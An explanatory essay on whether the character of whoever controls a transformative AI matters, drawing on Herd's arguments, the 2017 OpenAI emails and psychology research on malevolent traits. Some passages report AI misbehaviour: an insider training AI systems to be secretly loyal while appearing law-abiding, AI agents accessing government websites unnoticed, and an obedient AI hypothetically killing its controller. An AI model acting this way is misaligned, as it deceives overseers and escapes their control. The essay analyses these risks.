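# How much the character of whoever controls a transformative AI matters, and whether minimal decency is enough

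## What it means for someone to control a transformative AI

A transformative AI is one capable enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. No AI had done so by late 2026, though several companies were trying to build one that would. Much of the discussion uses the related term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, explain as a hypothetical stage at which AI matches human cognitive abilities in any subject. A system with large gaps in its abilities might remake the economy without being AGI, but the question of who should be in charge is much the same for both kinds of AI.

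The controller of a transformative AI is the person or group whose instructions it actually follows. If there is such a person, a great deal may depend on their character. Some writers hold that almost anyone who is not actively sadistic or destructive would be good enough. Others answer that even a kind person should not hold such power unless other people can refuse and overrule them.

Both sides assume that the AI obeys somebody, which may not be true. If an AI acts on nobody's orders, it has no controller whose character could affect what it does. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the US securities regulator some months earlier, and that the company had not noticed at the time.

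The words "in fact" also matter, because the person in control may not be the one at the top of the organisation chart. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power at the research centre Forethought, described one way this could happen. Someone inside an AI company might train its systems to seem law-abiding and public-spirited while secretly serving that person, so customers, directors and ministers would wrongly believe the systems were following their orders.

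### Why obedience leaves the question open

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have spent much of their effort on the idea of giving an AI human values and letting it act on them. An instruction-following AI instead does what its controller tells it to do. Alignment researcher Seth Herd argues in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that developers will probably build the first AGIs to follow instructions.

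He models this kind of AI on a good employee. If the boss asks such an employee to raise the sales of one product, they don't do it by taking sales from another, because the boss might not want that. If the boss asks them to open a European division, they come back with plans before committing the budget. They don't clear the boss's diary without asking, even if they feel sure that the boss deep down wants a holiday. An AI of this kind would try to do what the person instructing it meant, and would check before doing anything consequential.

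Herd expects developers to like this design because they wouldn't have to settle ethics before turning the AI on. People can agree on some near-term improvements and work out the rest later, even though nobody knows how to specify what humanity should want for the far future. An AI that follows instructions would also stop when told to. If the first attempt at training goes slightly wrong, the people in charge can question the system, order it to tell the truth about its goals, and retrain it. Those corrections take time, and Herd thinks the step from roughly human to superhuman ability will take months or years. He concedes that if it took days, the scheme might be unworkable. He also concedes that an AI could take obedience to an extreme, for instance by killing its controller after the first instruction so that no later one could interrupt the work.

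This is a forecast about what will appeal to developers, with a list of ways it could fail. It seems plausible, though limited. The commercial models of 2026 are not fully obedient, since they refuse some of what their users ask. But the developers trained those refusals in and can presumably train them out, so the refusals constrain customers much more than they constrain the developers.

Making an AI obedient does not settle whom it should obey. An AI that follows instructions perfectly will distribute a vaccine to a province or withhold it with equal skill, depending on its orders. Herd says that his proposal makes this one difficulty worse. People would compete to be in charge, and he fears that particularly vicious people might win, as he thinks they often have in the past. He would not want the position himself, because it "would paint a target on my back". He thinks the most likely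 outcome is that engineers solve the technical problem and society then fails to solve the political one.

### One person, a small group, and checked control

Davidson's interview describes how one person could have sole control. If AI systems could do all the technical work at an AI company and were fully obedient, the head of the company could tell them how to build the next system and what values to give it, and they would do so. No other human would need to take part, or even know.

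A small group could also control a transformative AI. In a September 2017 email to a fellow founder of OpenAI, later published by OpenAI (2024), Elon Musk described a board of twelve people, or about sixteen if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Most new members could join only if all but one of the sitting members agreed, and the same rule would apply to removals. Members of such a board could outvote one another, so none would rule alone, but everyone else would have very little power over them.

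Checked control means that others can refuse, review or reverse the controller's decisions, or end their control. An AI company with a human workforce has some unplanned checks of this kind. Davidson points out that hundreds of people worked on GPT-5. A manager who wanted to make the model serve private ends would have had to get the work past them, and some might have noticed and reported it. A company can also have formal checks designed for this purpose, such as a board that can dismiss the chief executive.

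The line between sole and shared control is blurry. A board whose members always agree behaves like one person, and a check that nobody dares to use does little to limit power. The distinction is still important, because the character of whoever gives the orders matters more when fewer people can say no.

### What counts as character

Character here covers what a person wants for other people, how far they hold back from using their power, and whether they let others correct them. These traits do not always go together. A ruler who wishes everyone well may still treat every objection as sabotage, and a cold, self-interested ruler may keep to agreed limits out of prudence or habit.

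Competence, as distinct from character, is knowing how to bring about what one wants. In ordinary politics the two are hard to separate, since a well-meaning but incompetent leader can do as much damage as a capable and malicious one. An instruction-following AI would make them easier to separate. A controller with no idea how to end malaria could order the AI to end it, and the AI would supply the medicine, the logistics and the budget, but the controller would still have to want to give the order.

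Competence still matters, because somebody must ask sensible questions and recognise good advice. Herd bases some of his optimism on the people in charge having "the basic sense to ask for help" from the AI. But the AI can supply knowledge that a controller lacks, whereas a controller without goodwill has no reason to ask the AI for that.

### The OpenAI emails of 2017

OpenAI's founders argued about much of this in 2017, when they had a few dozen staff and no widely known product. They had started OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, but by the summer of 2017 they had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, that only a for-profit company could raise it, and that someone would have to run that company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the chief executive's job and absolute control. Musk put it more mildly in an email, writing that he would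 "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, and that he would have a quarter of the influence on a sixteen-member board.

On 20 September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and to Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them that control was extremely important to him. For instance, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he said he hated the job. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and thought it was a bad idea to create a structure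 in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

Musk had apparently told the two that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. Their threat to resign would therefore stop working at about the time they most needed it.

The email's sentences about control also appear in the copy from the court record in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* and in the news agency report in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, so their wording is not in serious doubt. This corroboration matters because OpenAI was a party to a lawsuit when it published the email and had good reason to choose its extracts carefully. The full text is also less flattering to OpenAI than the company's summary. Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that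 they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and that they did not know whether AGI was truly his main motive. They then admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. He left its board in 2018.

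The founders proposed two different remedies. Musk wanted to choose directors for their character, asking for people with "strong & sensible morals". Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about character, but they asked for a structure that would not depend on resolving those doubts.

Altman took their side of the argument when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the jury that the founders did not think one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026). He said that Musk had promised to cede some power over time but would not commit to it in writing, and that in his experience founders of thriving companies usually refuse to give up control. When the others asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk supposedly said that control might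 pass to his children. This is the testimony of a defendant about a commercial rival. Musk's lawyers raised the same kind of question about Altman, and Gold and Delouya note that OpenAI board members and executives had testified to his resistance to the board's oversight and his alleged dishonesty.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose, but the court never decided who was right. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explained. The verdict form covered only whether he had sued in time, and The Decoder's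 *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that Musk would appeal. The emails are therefore good evidence of what the founders feared in 2017, but they do not establish what Musk would have done with the control he asked for.

### Who can give the orders in late 2026

Anyone with a subscription can instruct a leading AI model, but the developer sets the terms, and the head of the company has a large say in them. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on how his company's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. Altman believes the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and that a handful of executives and officials now make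 such decisions without political accountability. The article is advocacy, but Altman's remark supports its claim about executives.

On paper, chief executives answer to boards. OpenAI's board used its authority on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, retells what came next: the employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back within four days, while most of the directors who had removed him departed. The board's legal power was real, and it was not enough. (One could also read the episode as employees and investors checking the board, which is a reminder that checks do not always push towards caution.)

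Anthropic has a more elaborate arrangement, which it kept when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust set up to protect the company's mission can appoint a majority of the directors. It is hard to tell from the documents whether the founders or the trust would prevail in a serious dispute over a powerful model, as OpenAI's four-day leadership crisis in 2023 suggests.

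Governments are less directly involved, at least in the United States. At the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits. Görgen points out that the accord gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Three weeks later, in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described the leading companies as creating a national structure to govern themselves.

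That could change quickly. Legislators can pass binding rules, and a state could take over the work. Davidson mentions national security as one reason people have proposed centralising AI development. The idea has existed inside the industry since at least July 2017, when Brockman sent Musk a three-step plan for OpenAI. A non-profit would give way to a for-profit company, and the company to a government project, which he dated with two question marks.

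## The argument that minimal decency is enough

Herd expects governments to take over the important decisions about AGI before it far surpasses human abilities. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* (2024), he points out that officials wouldn't have to build anything. They could tell a company that, for national security reasons, they would now decide how its system was used. This worries him because he fears that vicious people will win the contest for control. His limited optimism comes from a guess that the person in charge would not need to be especially good.

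### Herd's claim and his doubts

Herd describes character by a person's empathy-sadism balance, which is their wish for others' good minus their wish for others' harm. He thinks a person with a positive balance would probably do well as a controller. In an exchange about *How can we prevent AGI value drift?*, he hoped that 90 to 99% of humanity "would eventually make the world vastly better with their AGI".

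Herd's reason is that the controller could improve people's lives with very little effort, by telling the AI to make them better, looking over its proposals and picking some. He thinks a person would therefore only have to be slightly more inclined to help than to harm. He adds that no ruler has ever been in that position, since even the most powerful have had to worry about losing power and about dying fairly soon. He says he wouldn't trust Sam Altman with his lunch money, but he guesses that Altman would probably produce a very good future if he ruled forever.

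Herd holds this view tentatively. He abandoned a longer essay on the subject because writing it made him less certain. He had looked at hereditary monarchs, who come closest to having power they can't lose, and found a disturbing number of callous ones. He also thinks a lot would depend on the people around the controller, and that conflict with other people who controlled powerful AIs would leave more room for anger and fear. Even a controller who eventually did good might be bad for most people at first. In 2024 he suspected that only a dictator who was both strongly sociopathic and sadistic would never share such wealth, but added that he would "hate to gamble on this".

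That reluctance seems right given the stakes. Herd thinks a sadist with permanent control could create a future worse than death. Suppose 99 people in 100 would create a good future and the other would create a terrible one. Picking a person at random is then a better bet than having no future only if the terrible future is less than 99 times as bad as the good future is good. Nobody knows how to make that comparison with any confidence.

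### Three thresholds

A "decent" controller could mean at least three different things, and the argument is much stronger for some of them than for others.

The lowest threshold for minimal decency is the absence of sadism. The controller must not want others to suffer for its own sake or be bent on destruction, so someone who didn't care about other people at all would pass. They wouldn't torture anyone for fun, but they also wouldn't bother to order the AI to end malaria. If they wanted to build something in a valley where people lived, they would have no reason to spare it.

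A higher threshold requires some goodwill towards people in general. Herd's positive balance is closer to this, though his wording varies. If only a dictator who was both sociopathic and sadistic would refuse to share, a merely cold one would share, and it is unclear why.

Another problem with the idea of a balance is that it adds together a person's feelings about everybody. A controller who wished 99% of humanity well and wanted the remaining 1% to suffer would have a strongly positive balance, even though about 80 million people would be their victims.

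The most demanding threshold requires some goodwill towards every being the controller's decisions affect, including foreigners, hated minorities, animals, and any AI systems that turn out to be able to suffer. A controller with 80 million victims would fail it, but it is also much less plausible that 90 to 99% of people would pass.

A test for sadism would also miss some dangerous people. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus says he is most worried about malevolent personality traits and fanatical ideologies. A fanatic may take no pleasure in suffering and feel real warmth towards most people, while believing that the rest have to die.

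### The five premises

The argument for a low threshold depends on roughly five premises:

1. Abundance makes helping others almost free.
2. Nearly everyone has a little goodwill, and it extends to the people their decisions affect.
3. Rulers are cruel mostly in order to keep power, so a ruler who can't lose power has little reason to be cruel.
4. Time and good advice improve what a person wants.
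5. Whoever gains control will probably be above the threshold, and will stay above it.

The core of the argument is that a person with even a slight desire to help others will probably do so if abundance means they give up almost nothing by helping.

The premise about cruelty answers the objection that people with great power have often treated their subjects terribly. Habryka relies on this premise in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what a person would want if they knew more and thought longer.

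The premise about time covers controllers who start out selfish and competitive. Herd says many people are like this now, but he expects absolute control to make them less competitive over the years. The argument could hold without this premise if the controller had goodwill from the beginning.

The final premise connects people in general to the person who ends up in charge. Even if 99% of humanity would use this power well, the winner of a ruthless enough competition for it could come from the other 1%.

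### How many people have the goodwill

When a reader asked him for numbers, Herd guessed that 99% of humanity have a positive empathy-sadism balance. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), who uses Herd's terms and makes many of his arguments, similarly guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure. The commenter mentions a rough estimate that 10% of people are psychopaths who lack empathy, but thinks empathy comes in degrees and nobody has exactly none. If so, an argument that needs only a tiny amount of goodwill might still hold for someone very cold.

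That comment appears under a much more pessimistic post. The post gives a very rough guess that 5 to 50% of people value the suffering of others for its own sake and would keep hurting people even after they felt perfectly secure.

One reply to the post objects that this range mixes two kinds of cruelty. Some people would take revenge on particular enemies, or on a whole class of them, and otherwise leave the world in good shape. The person replying could just about believe that 5 to 50% of people are like this, though they doubted that the share was so large. Other people would want more suffering the more people there were. The reply puts these at under 5%, after reflection, on the grounds that the world would otherwise look very different. This distinction seems important. A ruler who torments a thousand enemies and lets billions of other people flourish has done something monstrous, but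 the future as a whole might still be very good. (It also means that the ruler passes the threshold of general goodwill while failing the most demanding one.)

The count also depends on what qualifies as sadism. Another commenter asked whether the post's "monsters" included people who value justice for its own sake, even when it involves some suffering. The author replied that hurting people in proportion to the harm they did seemed fair and that punishing someone's descendants for a small failure of self-control seemed monstrous, with a grey area in between. Someone who believes that unbelievers deserve eternal torture would say that they want justice. If that counts as wanting suffering for its own sake, the share of people who fail the test could be well above 1%.

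The reader who had asked Herd for his numbers was bewildered by them. They put narcissism at very roughly 6% of the population and sadism at 4%, and guessed that around 10% of people have at least one of narcissism, sadism and psychopathy. They also thought that more than half of people either are already malevolent or would be corrupted by this much power, and that more than half of the rest would ruin things despite good intentions. By those last two guesses, fewer than a quarter of people would do well.

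Herd's figures, as the same reader understood them, imply 89 to 98%. The gap is partly because the two are estimating different things. Herd is mostly asking whether a person wishes others well, while the reader is also asking whether the wish would survive power and whether the person would act on it wisely. None of these numbers comes from observing people with unlimited power, since nobody has had it. They help show where people disagree, but it would be a mistake to treat them as measurements.

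### What helping others costs a controller

Whether the controller can help others while giving up almost nothing depends on what they want for themselves. Suppose a controller with very little goodwill divides the world's output between themselves and everyone else, and gives everyone else's combined satisfaction a thousandth of the weight they give their own.

Suppose also that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources, which means that each doubling adds the same amount. Going from one house to two is then as good as going from 1,000 houses to 2,000. If the controller keeps an amount *c* and gives away an amount *g*, they will try to make this sum as large as possible:

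ln *c* + 0.001 × ln *g*

When the controller keeps *c* and gives away *g*, a little more output is worth 1/*c* per unit to them if kept and 0.001/*g* if given away. They will give until the two values are equal, which happens when *g* is a thousandth of *c*. Everyone else therefore receives about 0.1% of the total. If the economy were 10,000 times its present size, that 0.1% would be ten times current world output.

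Now suppose that satisfaction grows in proportion to resources, so that the thousandth house is as welcome as the first. However much the controller already has, each unit is worth 1 to them if they keep it and 0.001 if they give it away, so they keep everything. They would do the same however much their resources grew, even if a unit given away were worth 0.9 to them.

So whether abundance makes the controller generous depends on how close their own wants are to being satisfied. When those wants are nearly satisfied, another palace or yacht is worth so little to them that even a faint concern for other people outweighs it.

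The amount of growth matters too. This table shows what everyone else would receive in the logarithmic case, as a multiple of today's world output:

| Size of the economy (today = 1) | Weight of 0.001 | Weight of 0.0001 | Weight of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.001, the economy would have to grow about a thousandfold before everyone else had as much as the world produces now. If it grew only tenfold, and the controller could take whatever they liked, everyone else would have to live on a hundredth of today's output, and most of them would die. The less goodwill the controller has, the more growth it takes to make up for it, so the smallest bit of goodwill is not always enough. Herd's "eventually" could cover a long and terrible period. The absence of sadism is also too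 low a threshold, because an indifferent controller gives nothing at any level of wealth, as the column for a weight of zero shows.

The calculation may be too pessimistic in one respect, since it treats the rest of humanity as a single person. Suppose instead that the controller weights each other person's satisfaction at 0.001 of their own. In the logarithmic case, each person would receive a thousandth of what the controller keeps. With eight billion people, the controller would keep about one part in eight million of the total, and everyone else would be well off even without any growth. Real goodwill probably falls between these two versions, since most people care more about a disaster that kills a million than about one that kills a thousand, but not a thousand times more.

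### Wants that have no limit

The argument is easiest to make about people who want palaces and yachts. One objection is that some people have desires that could never be satisfied, such as for status, conquest or the completion of some cosmic project.

Even a wish to stay alive might be like this. A commenter on Habryka's post suggests that a very selfish ruler might not care to create a large civilisation at all. They might store most of the available resources to prolong their own life, and keep only a small bubble of activity around themselves, where everyone lived and died at their whim. Every star set aside would extend the ruler's life further, so they would never have plenty to spare. And since the bubble would contain nearly everyone who existed, no flourishing civilisation outside it would outweigh the terror inside.

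The reply in that discussion was that the vast majority of people seem to want children, and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the cosmos. This reasonably answers the worry about an empty universe, but it is less comforting for people alive today, because a ruler could fill the galaxy with their own descendants and do nothing for anyone else.

A better reply is that even a controller with unlimited wants could provide for other people if they need only a tiny part of what the controller could have. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A controller who wanted all of the Sun's energy for some enormous project could leave the Earth its daylight and lose less than a billionth of the project, and would do so if they cared more about the lives of everyone on Earth than about that billionth. The linear calculation above misses this because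 it assumes that a unit of resources is no more valuable to a starving person than to a rich one. If urgent needs count for more, the controller might meet them but would have less reason to share anything beyond that, so people might get enough to live on and very little of the new wealth.

The reply fails if the controller wants other people to have less. Someone who wants to be above everyone else loses something whenever others rise, no matter how many resources are available. The same commenter thinks that plenty of people enjoy having power over others, and that terrorising people gives a different pleasure from being admired. Someone who enjoys that kind of power would always lose something they value by helping their victims.

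Herd hopes that status could work in everyone's favour, since many people would enjoy being known as the hero who brought humanity into a golden age. The reader who challenged his numbers thought this might be true of a medieval king, who has to do something good before people will praise him. But a controller with a powerful enough AI could rewire everyone's brains to adore them, or create worlds full of suffering people in order to rescue them. A desire for praise is therefore a poor substitute for goodwill, because rewiring brains may be the most convenient way to win applause, but a controller who wants people to be well off has no use for it.

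Another participant in the discussion of Habryka's post suggested that a sadist really wants the feeling of dominating others, which an AI could supply without any victims, but added that they would rather not bet the fate of the world on this. A simulated feeling might satisfy some people. But many people want real things to happen and would turn down a pleasant illusion, probably including some of those who want to dominate others.

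## Who gains control, and whether power changes them

Whoever ends up controlling a transformative AI will have won an election or a boardroom fight, or taken control in secret, rather than been picked at random from the public. These routes to power may favour people whom almost nobody would want in charge. Even a decent person who gained control might change once no one could refuse them.

### The four malevolent traits

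Most research on this question concerns four personality traits. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) defines Machiavellianism as manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance and a great need for admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with callousness and a lack of guilt. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

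The traits tend to occur together, and they come in degrees. Althaus and Baumann point out that plenty of people flatter their bosses or enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment, but very few would kill their former friends to secure their position. The two researchers use "malevolent" for people who have at least some of the traits to a very high degree.

Of the four traits, only sadism puts someone below the lowest threshold for decency, but narcissists may crave status in a way that abundance can't satisfy.

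### How common psychopathy is

Psychopathy has the best prevalence figures of the four. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. They estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 7.9%. In the studies that allowed a comparison, the rate was 7.9% among men and 2.9% among women.

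Estimates of the rate of psychopathy depend heavily on the measure. The rate was 1.2% in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the standard clinical instrument, or its short version, and 5.4% in studies that used other measures. On the full checklist, a trained assessor scores 20 items from an interview and the person's files, and usually calls someone a psychopath at 30 or more out of 40. Most of the studies used self-report questionnaires instead. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

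The checklist behind the lower figure was designed for prisoners, and some of its items concern juvenile delinquency and breaches of parole. A callous person who has never been arrested will score low on those items. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people combine cruelty, grandiosity and a lack of guilt with good impulse control, so the checklist may miss people who could plan a long campaign for power.

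The rough figure of 10% psychopaths from the online debate about Herd's argument looks too high. Herd's own guess that 1% of people have more sadism than empathy is unconfirmed, because nobody has measured that balance. Psychologists score the two on separate scales with different units, so subtracting one score from the other would be meaningless.

### Experiments on everyday sadism

Psychologists used to study sadism mostly in criminals or as a sexual preference. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) looked for it in psychology students in two experiments, each with usable data from 71 participants.

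In the first study, students had to choose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning toilets, and enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. About 27% of the students chose to kill and another 27% chose to help.

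Students who had agreed more strongly with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting" were more likely to choose the job of killing bugs. The odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the sadism score. Among the high scorers, those who killed bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did another job. The result about job choice is fragile, since it was not statistically significant without adjusting for gender and fear of bugs.

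The second experiment is more relevant to the question of power. Students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent, and the winner of each round could blast the loser with loud noise. The opponent always chose a blast of zero, so the students had no reason to retaliate. Some students could deliver a blast by pressing a button, while others first had to count letters in pages of nonsense text, which was easy but very dull.

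When hurting the opponent took no effort, students high in sadism, psychopathy or narcissism gave stronger blasts. The more sadistic students also made their blasts stronger once they saw that the opponent would not retaliate. When students had to do the boring task first, only sadism was linked to hurting the opponent more often. This last result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the group had only 39 students and the link could fairly easily have been chance once Buckels and colleagues adjusted for the other traits (*p* = 0.08).

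If the pattern is real, it counts against the idea that only sadists are dangerous. Effort deterred the psychopathic and narcissistic students, and an AI that follows instructions removes that effort. A controller who would never bother to persecute anyone personally could order the AI to do it.

Newer research leaves some doubt about what the questionnaires measure. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* compared people's scores for everyday sadism with their reactions to short descriptions of someone causing emotional harm. The scores correlated at 0.37 with willingness to do similar harm, but only at 0.13 with positive feelings about it (0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one). So a high score may be a better sign that a person is ready to hurt others than that they enjoy it.

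### What the evidence on leaders shows

Sanz-García and colleagues found psychopathy in 12.9% of people sampled from organisations and 1.9% of people sampled from the community. At face value, the odds were between seven and eight times as high in organisations. But the 12.9% comes from three studies totalling 668 people, many of whom were not leaders. One sample consisted of purchasing and supply professionals, and nearly half of another were junior staff at an advertising agency. The rate was also high among university students (8.1%), who had generally not risen to positions of power.

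A larger body of research points to a much smaller effect. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, a weak negative correlation with being an effective one, and a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, which means leading by inspiring and developing people. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

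The average combines different results for men and women. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, while for women there was almost no link. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms concluded that organisations are failing to screen out dangerous men. The result for men matters here because men run most of the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments.

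The other traits follow different patterns. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another pooled analysis, linked narcissism to becoming a leader but not to leading well, and the link seemed to come from narcissists being more extraverted. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) reports an analysis of 163 samples by Alexander Marbut and colleagues, which found that Machiavellians were neither more nor less likely than others to hold leadership positions. Their subordinates experienced more abuse and burnout, but their bosses and colleagues rated them as no less effective.

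No comparable analysis covers sadism and leadership, so the trait that matters most to the lowest threshold is the one with the least evidence.

### From a weak correlation to one controller

A weak correlation among ordinary managers can still matter at the very top. Suppose that a malevolent trait and the qualities that win power both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.1. Among people in the top one in a million for those qualities, about 3% would be in the top 1% for the trait, three times the normal share. With a correlation of 0.2, the figure would be about 9%.

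This calculation assumes that the same pattern holds at the extremes, which it may not. Landay and colleagues found that the relationships were slightly curved, and Landay and Harms suggest that leaders do best with a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies. Boldness helps a leader make hard decisions, while recklessness and nastiness mostly frighten people. If people with extreme levels of these tendencies tend to ruin their own careers, the calculation overstates the danger.

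If 1% of people are unfit, there is one unfit person for every 99 fit ones. If an unfit person has five times the odds of gaining control, the chance of an unfit controller is 5 in 104, or about 5%. At ten times the odds, it is 10 in 109, or about 9%. The table also includes results for two other rates of unfitness, the pooled rate for psychopathy and the 10% that one of Herd's readers guessed for people with at least one of narcissism, sadism and psychopathy.

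| Share of people who are unfit | Same odds of gaining control | Twice the odds | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 9% | 19% | 32% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |

The commenter who argues much as Herd does puts the share of people with more sadism than empathy at 1%, but the chance of such a ruler at about 10%, because the commenter thinks psychopaths are overrepresented among the powerful. That would require people with more sadism than empathy to be eleven times as likely as others to gain power. The research on leaders gives no reason to think their advantage is that large, so the estimate seems to err on the high side.

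The base rate is more doubtful. A rate of 1% is reasonable if "unfit" means that someone would want others to suffer even if they themselves were perfectly secure. If it also includes people who feel nothing for anyone, the rate in the second row may be more accurate, and a fivefold advantage would make the chance of a bad controller nearly one in five. How we define "unfit" therefore matters as much as how ruthless we think politics is.

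### Whether the climb rewards competence or callousness

One common argument is that people rising to power repeatedly have to choose between hurting someone and losing an opportunity. Kind people will sometimes give up the opportunity, so fewer of them will reach the top. People who enjoy power over others also have more to gain from a high position and may work harder to get one.

Being willing to hurt people is different from wanting to hurt them. A surgeon has to be willing to cut people open, but someone who enjoyed cutting would not make a better surgeon. Ambitious people need allies, and a sadist's bad reputation will tend to drive them away. Sadists also tend to waste effort on pointless fights. So somebody who cares only about winning should usually beat somebody who also wants the loser to suffer.

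This reply seems right about sadism, and there is some evidence that callousness is a disadvantage too. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes an analysis of 166 samples in which people with stronger psychopathic traits did their jobs less well and helped their colleagues less. But the reply doesn't answer the argument about indifference. If the climb to power rewards people who can harm others without being troubled by it, it will produce fewer sadists than one might fear and more controllers who would share nothing with others.

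*Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites earlier research in which psychopathy was associated with the number of leadership positions people had held, but not with whether their peers saw them as informal leaders. A callous person may impress those who appoint leaders more than those who work alongside that person.

This suggests that the route to control matters. Chief executives who get the job openly have to satisfy directors and keep a staff, and both groups may notice how the executives treat people. Someone who trains a company's AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, as Davidson fears, avoids much of that scrutiny and has to be willing to deceive everyone they work with. Studies of ordinary managers probably understate how strongly this second route selects for bad character, though nobody knows by how much.

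Who gains control also depends on who declines to compete, and many decent people might share Herd's reluctance to hold such power. Althaus and Baumann note that a hereditary monarchy or a lottery would at least put malevolent people in power no more often than chance. Fierce competition could put them there more often, though good selection procedures could do better than chance.

### Whether power corrupts or reveals

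Power could make a person behave worse in two ways. It might change what they want, or it might let them act on wishes they always had. If power only reveals character, a good enough judge of character could pick a safe controller in advance. But if it changes what people want, someone could pass every test honestly and still become dangerous.

The noise experiment fits the idea that power reveals character rather than changing it. Students with psychopathic or narcissistic traits were harsher when they could harm someone without giving anything up, and nothing suggests that their wishes had changed in those few minutes. Althaus and Baumann also cite evidence that malevolent traits are fairly stable over people's lives, but almost all of those people lived among others who could say no to them.

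An experiment published by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues in 2015, which Althaus and Baumann cite on corruption, gives more support to the other view. Participants led groups in games for real money and decided what they and their followers would earn. Some options raised the leader's earnings but lowered the group's total. The researchers gave some leaders more followers and a wider choice of such options. In their first study, with 478 participants, both kinds of extra power made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

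Their second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. People who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Selfish choices were most common among leaders with both a lot of power and high baseline testosterone.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in 2012, from a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. They found that this was because power made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision, and people with a weak one less alert to it.

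The two findings seem to conflict, but both may be right. In the second study, some participants felt powerful because they had just written about a time when they had power, whereas Bendahan's leaders had some actual power and repeated chances to profit from it. A person's moral self-image could improve their behaviour for an hour, then gradually weaken as they found reasons for each small exception.

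Experiments that work by making people feel powerful are also open to doubt. A 2010 study of 42 people seemed to show that expansive postures raised testosterone and made people more willing to gamble. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it with 200 people in 2015, participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and their gambling did not change. The failed replication concerns postures and doesn't refute the work on moral identity, but it shows that people can feel more powerful without behaving differently. This is less of a problem for Bendahan's result because his leaders' decisions actually set other people's pay.

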